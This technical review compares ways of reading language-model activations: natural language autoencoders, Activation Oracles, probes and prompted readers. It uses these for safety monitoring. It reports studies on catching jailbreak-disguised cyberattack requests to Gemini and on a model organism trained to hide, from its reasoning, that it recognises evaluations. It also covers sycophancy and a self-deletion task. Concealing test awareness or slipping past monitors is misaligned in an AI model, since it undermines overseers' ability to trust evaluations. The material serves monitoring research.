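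They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as their employment or marital status. The labels come from dialogues in which the target's replies to several questions reveal the same assumption. These labels are noisy, but they record the target's behaviour, whereas the classification labels for Activation Oracles record facts about a text.

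The result is partway between a bank of probes and a free-form reader. The decoder can answer new questions in words, as an oracle can, but its only information about the activations is a list that the encoder produced without access to the question. An auditor can inspect that list. For example, when the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

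That agreement is only as reliable as the descriptions, which a separate automated system writes after training by looking at the texts that activate each concept most. The description of the legal concept also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept could plausibly be active on many harmless requests too. In another example, the concepts that pointed to a male user had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

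Training first rewards lists that help predict the next few words, then rewards decoders that give the labelled answer. It doesn't reward concepts for making sense to people, and a fact about the target that has no bearing on the next 16 tokens is unlikely to be listed. The bottleneck can also remove information the decoder needs. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could recognise the harmful request in jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. On the most complicated jailbreak, bypassing the encoder more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

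On questions about users, though, the decoder roughly matched a LatentQA model that received the full activations, despite the bottleneck, when trained on at least 36 million tokens. A decoder that worked from the features of an ordinary SAE did poorly, which suggests that the encoder and decoder need to be trained together. An SAE may still be the better choice for people who want to read the concepts themselves, because SAEs with enough training data and 50 active features produced more interpretable concepts than the encoder did.

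### Natural language autoencoders

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, and so nobody can check a description directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two trainable copies of the target. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces the starting vector of a special token, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description. It is cut off at the layer from which the activation came, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original. If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and z is the description, the error is:

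error = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This doesn't work for the verbaliser, because its output is a sequence of separate word choices, and there is no smooth path from the error back through them. It learns by reinforcement instead. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes those with below-average error more likely. Here are four invented descriptions of an activation from the paracetamol message, with an average error of 0.45:

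| Description | Error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Feels ill after frequent doses of ibuprofen, wants an email to the boss | 0.20 | More likely |
| Informal British message about missing work | 0.35 | More likely |
| Somebody asks for help | 0.50 | Less likely |
| A recipe with a list of quantities | 0.75 | Less likely |

The first description names the wrong medicine but gives the best reconstruction, because an activation for ibuprofen probably lies close to one for paracetamol. The third is true but gives a worse reconstruction because it is vague. Reconstruction therefore rewards information about the activation, which is related to truth but not the same thing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from real descriptions, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more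 than deleting unrelated false ones. Both effects were noisy, so rewarding reconstruction seems to favour true descriptions only weakly.

The objective does not reward readable English either, so the verbaliser could use any code that the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 before reinforcement learning, then add a KL penalty during it to discourage the verbaliser from moving far from its earlier word choices. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, although the writing got worse during training.

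One drawback of the summaries is that Opus writes them without access to the activation. It sees a text that breaks off and has to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbaliser starts out by imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the later training.

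They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training on the summaries alone gives an NLA an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.8, a fifth of the variance is still missing from the reconstruction.

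A trained verbaliser can also be the starting point for an Activation Oracle. Oracles that started this way and were then trained on the LatentQA questions did better than one trained on those questions alone. Starting from context prediction was often about as good and took less compute. But after two million or more examples of reproducing the preceding tokens, the oracle reproduced them on one of the tests instead of answering the question.

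### More input and a reward for true claims

An activation from a single layer may not contain what an auditor is looking for. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on models with a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer, although it had not been trained on activations from that layer.

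They therefore give the verbaliser 28 activations from the same token, one from each layer from 8 to 35. A 29th input summarises the earlier tokens by averaging their activations, weighted by how well each matches the current one, much like the attention rule for pooling a probe's scores. Using these layers made the NLA more sensitive to information from early in the network. The summary of earlier tokens clearly helped on only one test, dating a passage of old prose.

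Giving the verbaliser the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens directly also made it copy more of the text. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying helps reconstruction because much of the activation can be predicted from the text. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA with neighbouring activations reached about 0.8.

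More training on reconstruction does not always help. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs got worse at dating prose and at naming the method the target had used on a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that this information may do little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbaliser drops it in favour of details that help more. The verbaliser could also drop information from the additional layers, because the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24.

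Their last change rewards accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the original text and four continuations of it and gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. The new reward is:

reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

The researchers scaled the bonus to account for about half of the variation in reward between descriptions of the same activation. A small bonus is enough because the reconstruction reward differs little between those descriptions. They applied it only for the last 50 of 550 steps, because descriptions became vague when false claims were penalised throughout training. Using the bonus for this short period made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but it also made the descriptions somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

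The judge can check claims only against the text and its continuations. Under its instructions, it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the target's internal state. For example, adding "the model suspects an overdose" to a description of the paracetamol activation would not change the bonus, whether or not the claim was true.

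## Accuracy on a concept that has labels

If a concept has labels, a researcher can ask every method the same yes/no question and count how often each method's answers match the labels, without anyone having to judge whether a description of an activation is true.

Suppose a team wants to find users at risk of serious harm. It fixes the question in advance, fits a probe to several thousand labelled messages and tests it on new ones. The test is in-distribution if the new messages come from the same source as the training messages, and out-of-distribution if there is a distribution shift, meaning they come from somewhere else. For example, the team might train its probe on short questions about medicines, then test it on messages about gas leaks or on conversations hundreds of pages long.

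The team can run a prompted text reader on the same tests, giving it at most a handful of the labelled examples. The team can use an activation reader with only its general training, or train it further on the same labels as the probe.

### Nine tasks about a model's reasoning

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) presents nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading a model's chain of thought. It compares linear, attention and SAE probes with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which reads the text, and with a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in the text.

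One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To label an example, the researchers cut a chain of thought short and had the model finish it 50 times. The label is "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the continuations, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded examples that met neither condition. The researchers also balanced the test set for length, because long chains are more likely to be near their end.

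The test chains were all about maths puzzles. The researchers trained one set of probes on maths and logic puzzles and another on non-mathematical tasks, including chemistry, ethical dilemmas and reading comprehension. Even the probes trained on non-mathematical tasks had AUROCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2 reached only 0.60 to 0.62 when its examples and threshold came from maths puzzles, and it did worse than chance when they came from chemistry. The test set has just 58 examples, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

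GPT-5.2 failed mainly because it nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end. The main score in these tasks is the share of positives a method catches multiplied by the share of negatives it correctly rejects, so random guessing gets 0.25 and always answering "yes" gets 0. With the threshold from chemistry, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" for 93% of a balanced test set, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 86% of the negatives and scored at most 0.14. Ivanova and colleagues repeatedly changed the prompt to try to remove this bias, but they do not claim to have found the best prompt or model.

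Results on the other tasks were less one-sided:

- **Self-deletion.** A user keeps telling Gemma 3 27B that its answer is wrong, and the method has to predict whether Gemma will use a command to delete itself. Linear and SAE probes scored highest, but their AUROCs were similar to GPT-5.2's, so most of the difference came from poorly chosen thresholds.
- **Reported confidence.** The method has to predict from a chain of thought whether the model will later report more or less confidence than usual. No method scored above 0.48, even in-distribution. The probes had only 286 training examples, all about ethical dilemmas, and their scores fell almost to zero on maths puzzles.
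- **Sycophancy.** The method has to tell whether the model agreed with a user's moral judgement only because the user had stated it. GPT-5.2 with a few labelled examples scored 0.825, and a linear probe trained on 6,456 chains of thought scored 0.809. When the question changed to whether a comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance.

In the sycophancy result, prompting is enough as long as the data stay the same. A team with access to GPT-5.2 would not have improved accuracy by collecting thousands of labels.

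On average across the seven main tasks, every trained classifier did better out-of-distribution than every version of the GPT-5.2 reader. Seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and no method was best on all of them. The word-frequency classifier was among the strongest methods, although it doesn't use activations. This suggests that the probes' advantage over GPT-5.2 came more from training on labels for the exact task than from access to the model's internals.

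*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version of the work, reports that human reviewers and leading language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks.

### An oracle trained on the same labels

The probes had two advantages over GPT-5.2, the activations and the labels, and that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. *Building Better Activation Oracles* made a more even comparison by training Activation Oracles directly on the tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, so the oracles and the probes learned from the same kind of input and the same labels. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them.

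The team gives this as practical advice and publishes no scores, so it is unclear how close the match was or whether it held out-of-distribution. The result is still informative, because an oracle is a far more flexible classifier than a weighted sum and should have done better if the activations contained much that a linear probe could not use. Perhaps they contained little more about these concepts, or the training sets were too small or too uniform for a large model to learn anything extra.

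The oracle also got worse at tasks outside the current group when the team trained it on groups of tasks one after another. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. The main reason to build an oracle is its ability to answer arbitrary questions, and specialising it in one concept may therefore weaken that ability.

An oracle can do fairly well on a labelled concept without such training. On a sycophancy task, the original Activation Oracle had an AUROC of 0.83, although its yes/no answers were no better than chance. Early in the project, the team also trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and are too unsure of it to present it as strong evidence.

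Readers that write free descriptions seem to be at a greater disadvantage. Sviatoslav Chalnev developed a version of the natural language autoencoder independently of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that his descriptions matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mostly as a sign of coordination between the autoencoder's two models and did not conclude that the descriptions were good.

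An experiment in the same paper suggests how a description can identify an activation and still be a poor classifier. It uses a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from different descriptions. The NLA's own description gave a more accurate reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a more accurate reconstruction than fluent copies with one claim made false, for example by changing only "trademark" to "copyright", just 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%). On average, making one claim false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while substituting another conversation's description increased it by almost 24 degrees.

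A yes/no concept is a single claim of this kind. Two descriptions could be identical except that one contains "the user is at risk" and the other "the user is not at risk", and their reconstruction errors would be about the same. A probe, however, is trained only to get that one claim right.

### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares how well probes and prompted text readers recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google researchers trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

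The concept is difficult because legitimate security work looks much like an attack. For instance, a question about how attackers got into Equifax in 2017 is harmless, but a request for instructions on breaking into a database is not. The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, mostly ordinary user traffic and short prompts that security experts had labelled. They then tested the probes on nine other sets, which all differed in some way from the data used to train them and choose thresholds.

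The largest difference was in length. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks by surrounding an attack request with code from public repositories. They made long harmless prompts in a similar way, and these average more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error in the table below covers all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

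| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
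| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe catches 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of long ones. Mean pooling causes this drop, because a 50-token request makes up only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt and so barely changes the average.

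The attention probe learns which tokens to weight heavily, so it should be able to find the request, but its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Suppose the key token of an attack has a raw weight of e⁸, or about 2,981, and every other token has a raw weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the key token gets 2,981/3,980, or 75%, of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.3%.

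### Probes for long inputs

The MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking a maximum. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yₜ for token t. It then scores every token with several learned vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum score, so this probe misses almost no long attacks. But each extra token could score high by chance. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token messages and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. The MultiMax probe in the table flags 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flags 82%.

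The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and averaging a single odd token with its neighbours usually reduces its effect. The probe misses 3.0% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although the researchers trained it only on short prompts.

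The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the system tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones that resemble MultiMax. The AlphaEvolve and rolling attention probes were clearly better than the older designs, but the data don't show which of the two is better.

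Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem and gave the lowest overall error of any probe. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

An in-distribution test would not have shown any of this. The researchers also tried their probes on nine ordinary classification datasets, including news topics and moral judgements, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of about 0.98 on these datasets, level with the best AlphaEvolve probe and ahead of logistic regression at 0.95. A team that chose its probe using similar data could easily have picked the plain attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks.

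### Prompted Gemini and the combined system

In the researchers' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have overall errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, lower than the 2.50% of one of the probes, a variant of rolling attention. The researchers nevertheless write that this probe outperforms all the language models. Because the error bars are wide, "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is the safer description. The probes were trained on about 3,200 labelled examples, while the language models had only a written instruction. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the language models' results.

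The two methods make different mistakes. On attack requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, the rolling attention probe missed 2.4% and prompted Flash missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories in which the request was a natural part of the plot, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. This may be because known jailbreaks leave the harmful request in the prompt, where a ten-token window can capture it, while the harm in a story may only be clear from the whole text.

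This makes it worthwhile to combine them. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and decides the clear cases. If its score falls between a lower and an upper threshold, the system asks the text reader instead:

- score at or below the lower threshold: harmless
- score between the thresholds: Flash decides
- score at or above the upper threshold: attack

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the combined system a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Past a certain point, sending more increased the error again, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash would have got wrong. The researchers chose the best setting using the test results, which probably makes it look slightly better than it would on new data. The error bars of most settings also overlap.

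### Evaluation awareness that a model keeps to itself

Attack requests leave evidence in the prompt. It is much harder to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, because two models can read the same prompt and only one of them may notice. Developers usually look for statements such as "this seems to be a test" in the chain of thought, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which that measure fell while recognition under direct questioning rose. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction, it identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate at which it mentioned them unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

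To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model not to discuss evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The label is whether the sign appears in the final answer.

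The sign seems to be a reasonable label for evaluation awareness, although it records recognition of exam questions better than evaluation awareness in general. When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers. When the prompt said that it was an evaluation, the rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Without either statement, the sign mostly followed exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test and far less often on safety tests, where the original model had often remarked on the suspicious intent of a request.

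Donnelly and colleagues built all their detectors on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. Four of their ten probes are directions between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. The other six come from the original model's reasoning, which another language model had labelled for remarks about being tested. They also tested the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely later, and an Activation Oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives AUROCs for activations taken just before the model began to reason. "Best probe" is the one with the highest median, and "prompt direction" is one of the four directions.

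| Test data | Best probe | Prompt direction | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method is reliable across the four datasets. The prompt direction scored 0.931 on BBH, but that score may only reflect the first word of each prompt. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets the direction scored slightly below 0.5, with 95% intervals that all include 0.5, so it was probably uninformative there.

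When Donnelly and colleagues added the same direction to the activations at several layers, the model used the sign in 40.8% of its answers to the harmful requests, up from 5.0%. A direction can therefore change a behaviour and still be a poor detector of it.

The oracle's median of 0.632 comes from the best of 18 ways of asking the question and reading the answer. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the best of the same 18 reached 0.580, so the training on activations added little. But the oracle had the highest score on EvalAwareBench, where the best probe was near chance. All the medians are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best version of each method using the same four datasets.

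This test was harder for the probes than the Gemini study because they had no labels from the model being examined. The difference between recognising exam questions and recognising evaluations in general may also have lowered their scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. The probes trained on remarks about exam-like questions should then have done best, but one of them was the weakest of the six, with a median of 0.477. Donnelly and colleagues did not test a probe trained on the sign itself, so their results don't show whether the activations contain a usable signal that these probes missed.

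### Learning a correlate of the concept

The word "emergency" caused one false alarm, but a feature that matches every training label can reverse a probe's whole ranking on new data. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the user is at risk and −1 if not. The second is 3 if the message is about medicine and −3 if not. In the training set, every at-risk message is about medicine and no harmless message is, so all the positives are (1, 3) and all the negatives are (−1, −3). The difference of means is then θ = (2, 6).

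On new messages from the same source, positives score 20 and negatives score −20, so the AUROC is 1. A message about a gas leak, (1, −3), is a positive but scores 2 − 18 = −16. A novelist's question about overdoses, (−1, 3), is a negative but scores −2 + 18 = 16. On a test set of such messages, the AUROC is 0. The probe's score depends mostly on the medicine entry, because that entry differs more between the classes in the training data.

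More varied data can solve this, but a better fitting method can't, because the training set has no message in which the two entries disagree. If half the at-risk messages were like the gas leak and half the harmless ones like the novelist's question, the class averages would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and θ would be (2, 0), which ignores medicine. Ivanova and colleagues saw something similar on the self-deletion task, where the linear and SAE probes did better on maths puzzles after training on a mix of other subjects than after training on maths and logic puzzles. They attribute this to the variety of the mix.

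Probes with excellent test scores can also respond to correlates of a concept. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained to separate deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B. These probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but they also responded to some texts that were only about deception. High accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, which Barez and colleagues describe as a correlational claim. The prompt direction in the evaluation study may have had the same weakness, since text that describes an evaluation differs in many ways from an exam question that a model recognises.

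Any method could exploit the model's uncertainty in the sycophancy task, because models were more likely to give in to the user when they were unsure. Ivanova and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data using only the model's uncertainty about its answer, measured at points along the chain of thought. A method with a similar score might be detecting uncertainty and nothing specific to sycophancy.

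### Whether readers avoid the problem

A prompted text reader gets the concept from the wording of the question, so it can't learn accidental patterns from a probe's training set. The training set in the example above would not lead it to confuse risk with medicine. This probably helps explain why prompted Flash did better than most probes on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, of which the probes' training data had only 41 examples. Flash missed 13.5% of these attacks, and the rolling attention probe missed 26.3%.

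But text readers have their own weaknesses under distribution shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, although nobody had trained it specifically on short attacks. GPT-5.2's prediction that the reasoning was about to end was also unrelated to the labels. Like a probe, a reader given labelled examples or a threshold from one dataset can carry over that dataset's peculiarities, as the drop from moral judgements to sarcasm suggests.

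Activation readers are more vulnerable to learning a correlated feature instead of the intended concept. Further training on a team's labels rewards an oracle for using any feature that predicts them, so, like a probe, it may learn to detect medicine instead of risk. An oracle without that training still depends on the questions and texts in its general training data. In the evaluation study, an oracle with only general training was no more reliable than the best probe.

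A developer who finds such a failure in a probe can add labelled examples of the kind it gets wrong and refit it. The obvious fix for a prompted reader is to rewrite the instruction, but eight alternative prompts for Gemini and repeated attempts to correct GPT-5.2 made little difference.

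## How many labels a probe needs

A developer can ask a language model which users are at risk before anyone has labelled a message, but a probe has to learn the concept from labelled examples. The crossover point is the smallest number of these examples at which a probe outscores the same model asked directly. It counts only the developer's own labels, not similar ones in the model's training data, and it doesn't account for the cost of labelling.

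To find the crossover, researchers train probes on larger and larger sets of labeled examples and plot the scores as a learning curve. The prompted model needs no training examples, so its score is a flat line on the same plot. The crossover is where the curve rises above that line.

### What moves the crossover

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured learning curves for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm somebody, and whether a reply does what the user asked. The table gives mean AUROCs for Gemma-3-27B probes trained on examples from the same sources as the test data.

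| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.733 | 0.840 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.961 (590 examples) |
| Harmful reply | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.948 (170 examples) |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.932 | 0.969 (300 examples) |

Checkervarty did not ask Gemma the questions directly, but suppose Gemma would score 0.90 on each. The harmful-reply probe would overtake it with between 30 and 80 examples, the high-stakes probe with about 80, and the instruction probe with between 80 and 170. If a better prompt raised Gemma's score to 0.95, the high-stakes probe would need between 170 and 590 examples to overtake it, and the harmful-reply probe would not reach that score with the examples available. Learning curves flatten as they rise, so a probe can need hundreds more labels to match a small improvement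 to the prompt.

To compare concepts, Checkervarty fitted each curve with this formula:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual gain. When language models wrote the training texts, the median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. On about a third of the curves, the uncertainty in m spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable than any single value.

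For any one kind of conversation, a probe needed a median of only 7 to 17 labeled examples for each of the three concepts. Instruction following needs more overall because it covers failures that have little in common, such as refusing a harmless question and repeating an earlier answer. A probe trained on real examples of these refusals scored near chance on every other kind of failure. High-stakes medical notes and high-stakes chats were much more interchangeable as training data.

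This leads to a rule for budgeting. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, a mixed training set needs about R times as many examples as a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Suppose the risk concept covers medicines, household gas and chemicals, self-harm, and violence at home, and T is 0.75. Then R is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.5, and a half-gain size of 10 for each kind becomes 25 for the mixture. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. It also predicts only the half-gain size, which is well below the number of labels at which the curve levels off.

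The crossover also depends on the model, because a more capable model gives better direct answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic texts slightly outscored the prompted model, with a mean AUROC of 0.887 against 0.877. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached 0.916, but the prompted model improved more and stayed ahead. The probe overtook it only after further training on labelled texts from the same sources as the test data. As few as 32 of these texts improved a probe already trained on about 8,000 synthetic ones. Larger models may also be easier to probe, since Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger Qwen3 models often needed fewer positive examples. The probe's accuracy for a given number of labels and the prompted model's accuracy can therefore both rise with model size.

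The choice of metric can change which method does better. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B but caught fewer cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. A team that can tolerate few false alarms may therefore need more labels than an AUROC curve suggests.

### Adding a question before probing

Two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared direct answers with several kinds of probe on a version of GPT-4o. They used three sources of data and held out a fifth of each for testing:

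- **Moderation.** Experts labelled 2,610 passages by hand for restricted content. The comparison covers harassment and violence.
- **SimpleQA.** This is a set of factual questions that its makers chose because GPT-4o finds them hard. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. The task is to tell right answers from wrong ones.
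- **Film reviews.** About 10,000 reviews from Rotten Tomatoes are either positive or negative.

For a direct answer, they asked GPT-4o whether the concept applied and scored the passage by the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". (A logit is the number a model gives a possible next token before converting it to a probability.) The plain probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the passage's last token, three-quarters of the way through the layers. The SAE probe takes the highest value each of about 512,000 features reaches in the passage, then uses the 1,000 features whose highest values differ most between the classes.

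The fourth method, prompted probing, adds a question to the text before probing the activations. The template gives the passage, then asks the model whether it contains violence and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". The probe uses the activation at the end of this prompt, just before the model answers. A longer template puts the question both before and after the passage. It worked slightly better, but a monitor with several questions then has to process the passage again for each one. Tillman and Mossing used the longer template for the direct answers and the shorter one for their main prompted probes, which gave the direct answers a small advantage.

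With enough training data, all the probes could outscore the direct answers. Prompted probes were generally the most accurate when labels were scarce, so they tended to overtake the direct answers first. Tillman and Mossing's summary doesn't give the number of labels each probe needed to do so. The prompted probes' lead over plain probes was also widest when labels were scarce, and with many labels the SAE probes were about as good as the prompted ones. The probes' advantage over direct answers was largest on SimpleQA. GPT-4o had answered each of the failed questions wrong five times out of five, so it may often have endorsed its own wrong answer when asked.

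The direct answers did not become more accurate when the researchers put between 1 and 32 labelled passages into the prompt as examples. On moderation, accuracy tended to fall as they added more. Many of these passages were hundreds of tokens long, which may have made the prompt harder to use.

### Why the question saves labels

When the prompt contains no question, the activation at the end of a passage mostly serves to predict what comes next, and the evidence of violence may be spread over earlier tokens. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather this evidence at the last token. If it does, the activations for the two classes should be further apart there, so the direction between them should be easier to estimate from a few examples.

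A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that activations have d independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and that the class averages are a distance Δ apart. A difference-of-means probe fitted to n positives and n negatives then has an AUROC of about

Φ(Δ² / √(2Δ² + 4d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4d/n comes from errors in estimating the d weights, and it shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 entries and a distance of 3, reaching an AUROC of 0.92 takes about 174 examples of each class. If the question doubles the distance to 6, it takes about 7. Real activations have correlated entries, so these numbers are only an illustration.

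In an earlier study, *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, with and without a written question. They compared how many labeled examples each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The question was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it did harm on a test of word meanings. Replacing answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names reduced the MNLI benefit by only about 150 examples. Most of that benefit therefore didn't depend on meaningful answer words, and a prompted probe doesn't use answer words.

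Asking the model a question does not always help a probe. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, reports that probes for correct answers did about as well when the prompt did not ask the model to verify the answer. But these probes were trained on up to 2,000 questions, and 1,000 worked nearly as well, so a shortage of labels was probably not limiting their performance.

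In the GPT-4o study, the benefit mostly held when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test with single messages and multi-turn conversations. At equal accuracy on the original kind of data, prompted probes matched or beat plain probes on the new kind in all four comparisons. SAE probes did worse than plain ones in two.

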